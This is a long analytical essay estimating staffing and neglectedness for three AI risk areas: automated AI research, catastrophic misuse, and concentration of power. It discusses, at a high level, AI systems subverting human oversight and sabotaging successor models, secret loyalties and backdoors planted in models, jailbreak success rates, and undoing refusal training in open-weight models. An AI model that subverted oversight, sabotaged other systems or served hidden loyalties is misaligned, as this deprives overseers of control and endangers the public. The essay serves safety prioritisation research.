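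With logarithmic returns, one more person adds 3.6 times as much value if 50 people already work on the problem as if 180 do. The best estimate of existing effort is somewhere in between. For example, if the 130 people in oversight and alignment each contribute half as much as someone in the dedicated group, effective effort is 115 people. The narrow figure of 50 suits someone deciding whether to measure or govern research automation, as long as they count only the benefits that such work could bring. The broad figure of 180 is better for someone who wants to stop automated researchers from sabotaging their successors.

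### From the first tests to company data

Most of this work is recent. At the start of 2024, METR was about a year old and the AI Futures Project did not exist. MLE-bench and RE-Bench, two of the first tests of whether AI agents could do machine learning research, came out late that year, and PaperBench followed in 2025.

Meanwhile, companies were adding automated research to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered machine learning R&D alongside biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic adopted a threshold for AI R&D that October, and in April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement one of the three categories of risk it tracks most closely. In these documents, automated research now had the same standing as the main misuse risks. A few people can write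 a threshold, but applying it requires some way to tell how much research AI is doing.

Measuring how much AI research had been automated was still difficult in early 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found that existing benchmarks mainly tested software engineering and had little to do with choosing which ideas to pursue. There was also hardly any data on the consequences, such as whether AI was raising safety teams' productivity as much as other teams', or how often its mistakes got past human reviewers. The paper proposed 14 metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the R&D budget goes on computing, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

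Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data on how much of their own research was being done by AI. This work was useful, but none of the headcounts include the people who did it. The amount of effort involved is unknown, because a published figure could have taken one analyst a few weeks or a team a year.

### Concern among AI researchers

Interviews are another way to gauge how seriously people took the problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Two earlier interview studies on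 automated research had involved only eight and five people.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make other AI risks worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, though several others, mostly academics, were not very concerned.

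This doesn't mean that four in five AI researchers share the worry, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about subjects such as recursive self-improvement or taken part in related workshops. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. Only 14% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested than the rest. One person devised the categories for the answers, no second coder checked them, and Claude did some of the sorting. At least one result is also unclear. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to do so.

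The contrast between companies and universities is more informative about effort. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company described regular internal discussions about AI improving itself. Academics often said that they or their colleagues had barely considered it, and one said that raising it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So a good deal of the thinking about research automation probably happened inside the companies that were automating their research. McAleese's count would not include that work, and outsiders could not easily build on it.

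Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a strong response when a company crosses them, but almost all favoured making companies disclose more.

### Rules for AI used inside companies

Disclosure matters because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how four sets of rules would handle this: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. Legislators had only recently begun to deal with the problem, as the two state laws were only months old.

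The federal bill was the weakest on this point. It would ban companies from deploying a model without meeting the bill's requirements, but it defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could run a very capable research system internally for years without triggering the ban. The bill would also let officials demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

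Laws in California and New York cover companies' internal use of AI models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks this use creates, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Regulators don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

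Kwon and Casper also describe a timing problem. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then in February trains it further and connects it to more internal tools. By March the model may be much more capable. If the company judges each change minor, it doesn't have to report any of them before the next quarterly summary. The European code handles this better because certain changes, such as more computing power or new tools, call for a fresh assessment. But the developer still decides whether a change is large enough to matter, and it must give regulators a detailed report only on models it puts on the market.

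Laws like these add less effort than they might seem to. They make companies do some risk assessment they might otherwise skip, and they create a channel for warnings. But a regulator who reads a summary four times a year does very little to supervise automated research. Government nuclear inspectors, by comparison, work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

Politicians became much more interested during 2026. In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). More than 1,100 AI workers also asked the US government to help pace AI development, in a statement covered by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

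In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna was also planning a bill, aimed more directly at research automation, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*.

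None of these proposals had become law by early December. They are better evidence of attention than of effort, since a few congressional staff can draft a bill. Working out how to define self-improvement, detect it and enforce a ban would take far more people. Several of the researchers interviewed in 2025 doubted that anyone could do this well, because a precise limit tends to miss the real danger and a vague one is hard to enforce.

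### Anthropic's delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

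Only part of this effort counts as work on research automation. Guarding model weights also reduces misuse, because it keeps them from criminals and foreign governments. Better alignment would help with almost any use of a model, including research.

The second measure was more specific. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research to make AI more powerful. The delay would give staff time to look for problems before the model began helping to build its successor. Staff could miss problems in a model that behaved well during that period, and Anthropic could end the experiment at any time. Still, the measure directly restricted research automation at a company that had strong commercial reasons to avoid such limits.

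Amodei also wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that limits itself may fall behind, but a law would impose the same limits on its competitors.

Neither the delay nor the wait is easy to convert into FTEs. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley says Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, who would be easier to count. He gives no figure, but if as many as 50 moved, they would equal the middle estimate for everyone who worked directly on research automation in 2025. Most would probably belong in the broad estimate, though, because alignment covers much more than automated research.

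The narrow group probably grew as well. If it grew at the field's rate of 20% a year, it would have had about 40 to 100 people by the end of 2026. Faster growth seems more likely, given the work at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR on measuring automation. If the group doubled after 2025, it would have had 65 to 155 people.

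## How much effort was already going into AI misuse, and how much of it counts?

The neglectedness argument assumes that misuse was well staffed, and by raw headcount it was. Meta and TikTok alone had about 80,000 people working on platform safety, whereas the middle estimate for research automation, broadly defined, is 180. But most of those 80,000 dealt with fraud, abuse and spam. The other large figures for misuse have the same problem, and the total shrinks by a factor of several thousand if each kind of work is weighted by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

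A catastrophe here means an attack that could kill millions, so phishing and deepfakes don't count, although they do plenty of harm.

### Platforms and AI companies

The figure of 80,000 comes from a US Senate hearing in January 2024, where the chief executives of Meta and TikTok each said that around 40,000 people worked on safety at their company. TikTok expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and later that year TikTok put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk as it moved more of the work to AI. These cuts matter little here because hardly any of this work addressed biological weapons.

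Safeguards staff at AI companies are far more relevant. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a pathogen has to type the request into the company's product, where a filter can block it and staff can close the account. AI companies rarely publish how many people work on safeguards. The Shallow Review leaves out misuse as a subject, but it covers safeguards that run while a model is in use, such as classifiers (models that screen requests and answers) and teams that respond to new jailbreaks. It estimates that at least 100 FTEs go into this work.

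Four smaller agendas in the review also bear on misuse. Testing models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, filtering harmful material out of training data, and making trained models forget such material each had 10 to 50 FTEs. Protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download, had 10 to 100. All five agendas together had at least 140 FTEs, and 250 seems a reasonable working figure.

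### Government testing bodies

Britain has the strongest of these, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). UK AISI's yearly budget was around £60 million ($80 million), so the new money would raise it by about two-thirds if spread over three years.

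The $80 million is an inference from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which put the allocation for the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $10 million a year and called that about an eighth of the British budget. CAISI recently took a new name that includes "Super Intelligence". Its funding had not changed for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which it considers too small for the job.

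CAISI had other troubles in 2026. A director hired in April left within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised with two White House officials reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By November it had stopped publishing them, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference, while other people thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

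Congress may also give the centre $20 million a year, under a bill that a House committee approved unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. Hiring is also difficult, because the people who can test these models earn much more at the companies that build them.

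The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the EU's AI Office in 2024. They include lawyers, economists and administrators who work on a law that covers far more than misuse, so only a few of them should be counted here.

### Biosecurity

The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Governments provided most of it, and philanthropy provided about $1 billion. Much of this money shouldn't count as effort against AI misuse, because it would do nothing against a new engineered pathogen. For example, it pays for vaccines against known diseases, or for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

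80,000 Hours thinks total spending on reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. It cites Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert who weighted existing spending by relevance and arrived at $1 billion to $10 billion. On these figures, an average dollar of the $130 billion in outbreak spending counts as about one to eight cents of relevant work. The efforts that 80,000 Hours considers most effective in the worst cases probably receive less than $100 million, or under 0.1% of the $130 billion.

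Some relevant work has also shrunk. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The cut matters for engineered pandemics because manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly.

In Britain, by contrast, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources. The full £300 million is about $400 million, at least four times what the most effective work was getting in a year. But the lab will presumably spend it over several years, "resources" may mean access to models rather than cash, and some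 of the work will be on ordinary outbreaks.

DNA-synthesis screening is cheap by comparison. It means that companies that make DNA to order check each sequence, and ideally each customer, before shipping. The need has been obvious since at least 2006, when *The Guardian* bought segments of smallpox DNA by post. Yet at the start of 2026 Britain still had no legal requirement to screen. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discussed the problem in a podcast interview (Wiblin, 2026). The think tank's analysis found that mandatory screening would be worth its cost even if Britain were the only country to adopt it. The EU was considering a requirement in its Biotech Act, and the US had one for federally funded research, although an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it.

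Screening also needs continual work to stay useful. Moulange described how researchers used ordinary AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of the poison ricin. The software predicted that these versions would still function, but they were different enough to get past the industry's standard checks.

### Cyber defence

Far more people work on cyber defence than on anything else in this comparison. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers. Most of them protect employers from theft, extortion and lost business.

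Government effort has also risen in some places and fallen in others. CISA, the US agency that defends civilian networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The British package of October 2026 included £70 million for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The rest of the £415 million was £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for biosecurity, the latter also reported in Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026).

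Little of this effort should count towards preventing a catastrophe that kills millions. In 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the main worry about cyberattacks is that they could give someone access to something worse, such as a nuclear arsenal or the information needed to make a biological weapon. Protecting a retailer's customer database does little to prevent either kind of access.

### One explicit discount

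The table below turns these figures into effective effort, with a weight of 1 for a person who works full time on catastrophic misuse. All the weights are guesses.

| Group | People | Weight | Effective FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and related technical research | 250 | 0.5 | 125 |
| UK, US and EU government bodies | 270 | 0.25 | 68 |
| Platform safety staff at Meta and TikTok | 80,000 | 0.001 | 80 |
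| The most relevant biosecurity work | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Cyber defence | 5,500,000 | 0.0001 | 550 |
| Total | about 5.6 million | | about 1,320 |

Safeguards researchers get a weight of a half because the same filters also have to catch fraud, child abuse material and attempts to hijack AI agents. Government staff get a quarter because they also do other work, such as writing standards and studying how to control AI systems. Their total includes an assumed 30 people at the American centre, which seems plausible on $10 million a year. For platform staff, one hour in a thousand is assumed to help prevent a catastrophe, and for cyber defence, one hour in ten thousand. The biosecurity row counts the full $100 million, at an assumed $200,000 per person per year.

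Effective effort on research automation was about 115 people if each person working on oversight and alignment counted as half, so misuse had roughly 11 times as much. If the two problems are equally important and tractable and returns are logarithmic, one more person would do about 11 times as much good on research automation as on misuse. If returns fall more slowly, with η = 0.5, that person would do a little over three times as much good. This only weakly supports the neglectedness argument, because 80,000 Hours treats even a tenfold difference in effort as a close call.

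The result is also sensitive to how much work is counted. The gap would be 55-fold if one hour in a thousand of cyber defence counted, and about 50-fold if biosecurity counted at $1 billion, the bottom of Lewis's range, instead of $100 million. If only the first two rows counted, misuse would have had 193 effective FTEs, 1.7 times as many as research automation.

For a machine learning researcher, the smallest of these ratios is probably the most useful. A biological attack has to get past several defences. The attacker needs help from a model, then a supplier has to ship the DNA, and then the disease has to spread before anyone contains it. If the chances of getting past these stages are a, b and c, the chance of a catastrophe from one attempt is

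a × b × c

People who develop vaccines and protective equipment reduce c. If they halved it, better safeguards, which reduce a, would be worth half as much, because half of the attacks the safeguards stopped would have failed anyway. The size of this effect depends on how well the developers succeed and has little to do with how many of them there are. They also don't use up any of the good projects in safeguards research, so it would be a mistake to add every biosecurity worker to the number of people competing for those projects.

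This also applies in the other direction. A biologist deciding whether to work on masks or air filtration should look at how crowded that work is, and 80,000 Hours' figure of under $100 million suggests that the best of it is not very crowded.

### Weak attackers and powerful ones

These totals are all for misuse as a whole. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argues that the word "misuse" covers two very different problems.

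In one, weak actors gain the ability to do enormous damage. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon it could not otherwise make. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, seriously tried to make biological weapons and failed, but a similar group with a capable model might succeed. The danger is greatest where attack is easier than defence, since otherwise defenders could use the same AI to protect themselves.

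In the other case, people who are already powerful gain much more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within and then run a surveillance state that no opposition could overthrow, or an AI company's chief executive might try to take control of a country.

Refusals, filters and the removal of dangerous training data address only the first problem. They stop a customer from getting certain kinds of help, but a chief executive can ask for a version of the model without them, and a government might take the model over. Shlegeris suggests making companies more transparent, so that a small conspiracy would be harder to hide, and improving security against thieves and insiders. A reader of his argument pointed out that even good security does not prevent misuse by someone who is fully authorised to use the system.

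Another reader thought Shlegeris was too dismissive of refusals. If the standard model reliably refuses to help with a coup, the plotters need an unrestricted version, and a company can require several people to approve access to it. This is a fair point about a chief executive acting almost alone, but it is less convincing for a government that orders the company to cooperate, or for uses such as watching dissidents, which officials can break into ordinary-looking tasks.

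Shlegeris worries that people will justify work on terrorism by pointing to misuse in general, and then neglect concentration of power. The counts above illustrate this risk, because almost none of the 1,320 effective FTEs would do anything about a coup. They measure only effort on terrorism, so they give no reason to think that enough effort was going into concentration of power.

### How well did safeguards on closed models work?

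A large effort could still leave a lot to do if it had achieved little. Work on misuse had made real progress on closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. Moulange said in January 2026 that the UK institute's best testers needed hours to jailbreak a leading model, up from minutes. He thought Anthropic's classifiers were the best in the field.

Other evidence is less encouraging. 80,000 Hours cites an October 2025 paper in which human testers got past the protections every time, and automated attacks that adapted to the defences usually succeeded about 90% of the time. The two findings are compatible because persistent experts get through, but it now takes them longer, giving a company more time to notice the attempts and close the account.

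How much that helps depends on who the attackers are. According to Moulange, tests and company safety policies have concentrated too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. Most studies of novices have found little sign that AI gives them meaningful help with biological weapons. People with intermediate expertise, such as a rogue scientist or a small skilled group, probably gain the most, because they know enough to use the advice but still need it. Anthropic's tests fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave biologists with PhDs little help on weapons-related tasks, Claude 4 Opus gave them more, and Claude 4.5 Opus brought them close to a limit the company had set in advance.

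A filter that takes hours to defeat may stop most novices, but it is less likely to stop a patient group with a trained virologist. If Moulange is right, such groups are the bigger danger.

In the same November 2026 announcement that delayed Anthropic's next training run, Amodei said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had some of the best safeguards available, but they had not kept up with the abilities of its own models. This is good evidence that the work was unfinished, but weaker evidence that it was neglected, because a company that can't sell its best model until its filters improve has a strong reason to hire people who can improve them.

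### Open-weight models

Filters of this kind work only while the model stays on the company's computers, where the company can screen every request, keep records, suspend accounts and fix a new jailbreak for all users at once. Users of an open-weight model have their own copy, which they can run on their own hardware without a filter and without anyone else seeing what they ask. If the model was trained to refuse some requests, a small amount of further training can undo that, and the developer can't recall the model after releasing it.

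The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Chinese company Moonshot conducted a prominent test of this on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. According to the technology site The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The score therefore rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, which means the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

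Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which no company would want to remove from its product. The knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus is more specialised. One test score also doesn't show whether the model lost the most damaging techniques. Still, the result suggests that filtering can't hold back this ability for long while models improve at that rate. The weights became public on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power could then try to train the missing material back in.

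Moulange estimated that doing this for a model trained without dangerous biological data would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. He expected the cost to fall to thousands of dollars within two years, because effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, was growing about tenfold a year.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Even if a closed model's filters were perfect, an attacker could wait about that long and download something similar. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses, which is why Moulange wants them to get new models before the public does. Without that preparation, further improvements to closed-model filters mostly delay misuse.

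Many of the most specialised AI tools in biology have never had a company controlling access to them. Their developers have published the weights, code and data, so an extra hundred people working on chatbot filters would not make these tools harder to misuse.

### Was misuse crowded, or was the effort aimed elsewhere?

One could argue that misuse was already crowded. Governments were adding hundreds of millions in funding, companies had commercial reasons to improve their filters, and the most relevant misuse work already had several times as many people as research automation. If newcomers stayed away, others would probably do the work.

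This argument is persuasive for filters on closed models. More than 100 people already worked on them, and a donor who paid for another engineer at Anthropic would largely be paying for someone the company would have hired anyway. The argument is also fairly persuasive for general cyber defence, where customers pay for protection.

Misuse work that no company profits from is much less crowded. Moulange said that technologies to strengthen biological defences were "barely starting" to attract people and money, and mentioned only a few new startups. He works in this area and would like it to have more funding, and he was speaking nine months before Britain announced its laboratory. But the 80,000 Hours estimate supports his view, and there is no obvious business in screening a rival's DNA orders or protecting a model that its developer gives away. Counting these projects together with chatbot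 filters makes them look far more crowded than they are.

Some AI safety researchers stay out of biosecurity for a different reason. They expect a superintelligent AI to get around any defence, which would make the work pointless in the scenarios that worry them most. Moulange replies that even a superintelligence would need DNA, laboratory equipment and people or machines to use it, and that defenders can obstruct it at each step. Wiblin adds that AI might improve gradually, in which case a rogue system would be only somewhat ahead of human experts, and every extra obstacle would make an attack less attractive to it. If they are right, DNA screening also reduces the danger from automated AI research that goes wrong, and part of its cost should count as spending on that problem.

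Protection for open-weight models is the hardest of these areas to judge. Perhaps 10 to 100 people were working on it, which is few for the size of the gap, but the problem may have no good technical solution. Moulange proposes giving a focused group 12 months to build the best safeguards it can, and having the field shift its effort to other defences if those safeguards turn out to be easy to remove.

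## Were structural risks and concentration of power more neglected than both?

Concentration of power was more neglected than both, according to published estimates. 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people work on it directly, fewer than on research automation and far fewer than on misuse. Probably even fewer work on gradual disempowerment, a slower structural risk. But many economists, competition officials, constitutional lawyers and democracy campaigners work on related questions, so how neglected these risks were depends on how much of that work would help reduce them.

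### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), about the danger that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now needs. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, describes how one person or a small group might come to control enough military AI:

- Developers might train military systems to obey a head of state instead of the law.
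- Someone at an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally while serving that person. Later generations could inherit the loyalty and carry it into the army.
- A company or country far ahead in hacking might take over many military systems at once, or disable them.

Small forces have carried out coups without AI. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such plots work when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, perhaps because officers fear bloodshed or can't tell what is happening. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but a plotter with AI could overpower people who would otherwise have resisted.

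AI could also help a ruler stay in power. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes would not hurt the regime and an uprising would be unlikely to succeed. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes even after the ruler dies.

A coup in one country would still leave the rest of the world outside the plotters' control, and Hadshar accepts that they could be far from gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing power would be concentrated isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, because someone also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Hadshar's explanation is convincing for a country that has automated nearly everything, but much less so for one that still needs its workers.

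### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control in which nobody seizes power and AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function.

The process could start with jobs. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as both staff and customers. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that don't. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

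Governments would then get most of their tax from AI companies and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. 80,000 Hours compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, which typically treat their citizens worse than countries that rely on income tax. Voters could try to stop the process, but the companies that profit from it would have growing sums to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. People might stay rich and lose only their influence. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

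David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answered two objections in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The first, which economists often raise, is that people will always find some work at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks people could become more trouble to employ than they are worth, much as few businesses would want a 12-year-old even for a dollar an hour. The second is that loyal AI advisers would warn their users in time. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but replies that people often see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate against it, and that a government might allow its citizens only AI systems that refuse to help them organise protests.

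*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because people losing their jobs would have good reason to interrupt that progress while they still could.

The two dangers could also come one after the other. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose influence until much of the military is automated, and then something like a coup happens.

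### Counting the people

Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on extreme concentration of power, and even fewer who did so full time. The 80,000 Hours career guide gives the number as "tens", but its footnote cites a table of historical GDP, evidently by mistake. Hadshar's profile is probably the real source, so the two numbers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

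The profile doesn't explain how Hadshar counted, but it names six organisations that had researched the problem or were interested in it: Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Forethought, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. As of September 2025, the only public grant programme that Hadshar knew of was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

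If "a few dozen" means 40 people who spend half their time on the problem, they amount to 20 FTEs. At the $200,000 per person assumed earlier for biosecurity, $4 million would pay for 20 FTEs for a year. Twenty FTEs is less than half of the 50 people who worked directly on research automation in 2025, and about a sixth of the effective total of 115.

Some people appear in both counts, however. The estimate for research automation includes between half and all of Forethought's eight staff. If one of them studies how an intelligence explosion could let a company overpower a government, that work belongs under both headings.

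Nobody seems to have published a count of the people working on gradual disempowerment. The 2025 paper had six authors, several of whom worked at universities or at organisations mainly focused on other things, such as the forecasting platform Metaculus. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* is an exploratory profile that mainly calls for more people to clarify the problem. A reasonable but rough guess would be ten full-time equivalents.

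Despite the small numbers, 80,000 Hours ranks concentration of power among the world's three most pressing problems, "nearly tied" with loss of control of advanced AI and engineered pandemics. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains that the list shows where additional people can do the most good. The ranking therefore already takes staffing into account, and the near tie doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours considers the three equally dangerous.

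About 1,000 people work on alignment and control, 25 times as many as the 40 assumed here for concentration of power. If returns are logarithmic and the next person would do equal good on either problem, the importance of concentration of power multiplied by its tractability must be about a twenty-fifth of the same product for alignment and control. 80,000 Hours probably didn't intend anything so exact. In the same update, it suggested that neglect might make power grabs even more important to work on than AI takeover, but also that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it.

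### How much related work would help?

Hadshar acknowledges that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society try to prevent milder concentrations of power. Their work should count to the extent that it would also help prevent extreme ones.

Legal research on unlawful orders is a good example of work that transfers to AI. Lawyers have spent a long time working out which orders a soldier must refuse, and AI developers could train military systems to refuse the same ones. This is part of an agenda called law-following AI, which 80,000 Hours considers promising. Someone still has to make the training reliable and stop a ruler from ordering systems without it.

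Some computer security research also applies to concentration of power. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, cites earlier work on hidden triggers, including a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI. A method that finds a trigger planted by a foreign spy might also find one planted by a chief executive.

Research on redistribution transfers much less well. A universal basic income could keep people out of poverty after AI takes their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can have plenty of money and still lose their say in how the economy develops. Duvenaud also expects that people who depended on such payments would have to campaign constantly for bigger ones, which would give the government a reason to weaken their political power. Economists have helped more with diagnosing the problem, since Kulveit and colleagues'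 paper builds on work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz about technology that replaces workers altogether.

Competition law comes somewhere in between. Regulators could stop a leading AI company from buying its closest rival, but could do little about a president who controlled the army's AI systems. Hadshar also warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies might make a coup by a company harder and a coup by officials easier.

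Research on democracy is similarly mixed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian rule and found the same features, including centralised data and gaps in oversight, under different kinds of government. These findings would help anyone trying to limit surveillance, but they are less useful for preventing a coup by an automated army because the features don't depend on advanced AI.

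Some work on misuse could make concentration of power worse. Restricting the most capable models to a few trusted users keeps them from terrorists, but it gives those users a bigger advantage over everyone else.

### Does low staffing mean there is little to do?

Perhaps so few people work on these problems because there are few workable projects. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours has found no convincing proposals either. On concentration of power, Hadshar isn't yet confident that any project could absorb a lot of people. Those who stand to gain are often powerful already and may be able to remove a safeguard once it gets in their way. Publicity could also give plotters ideas or persuade rivals to grab power first. If all this makes the problem 50 times less tractable than misuse, its neglect is no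 longer much of a reason to prioritize it.

The usual reply is that the first people to work in a field find its projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and by 2025 there were over a thousand. Research on gradual disempowerment may be at a similar early stage. A few months after the original paper, its co-author Douglas published a list of possible studies, many within reach of a motivated undergraduate (*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, 2025). For concentration of power, Hadshar suggests auditing models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether companies' rules for their models would stop the models from helping with a coup.

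The history of AI safety is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the small fields that grew and forget the ones that failed. The growth of AI safety also shows only that a thousand people found work to do, not that they reduced the risk.

But low staffing is poor evidence of intractability when hardly anyone has tried. Hadshar thinks concentration of power is so neglected that nobody can yet tell how tractable it is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risks from AI built their own intellectual world outside academia. Concentration of power may therefore be neglected partly because political scientists and constitutional lawyers, who might be the first to see useful projects, seldom come across the problem.

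The objection is more convincing for gradual disempowerment than for coups. A coup requires particular people to take particular steps, which others can try to block. Gradual disempowerment comes from competition between companies and between countries, so a country that opted out might just fall behind. Many of the early projects would improve understanding of the problem without doing much to stop it.

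### Adding a third option to the comparison

Anyone who prefers research automation to misuse because fewer people work on it should, by the same reasoning, consider concentration of power. The table below shows how important and tractable concentration of power would have to be, relative to each of the other two problems, for the next person to do equal good on it. It assumes logarithmic returns and the earlier effective totals of 115 people for research automation and 1,320 for misuse. The last two rows use a purely illustrative figure of 100,000 people doing related work worldwide.

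| Effort counted on concentration of power | Effective FTEs | Importance × tractability needed, relative to research automation | The same, relative to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated people only | 20 | 17% | 1.5% |
| Also one hour in 10,000 of related work | 30 | 26% | 2.3% |
| Also one hour in 1,000 of related work | 120 | 104% | 9% |

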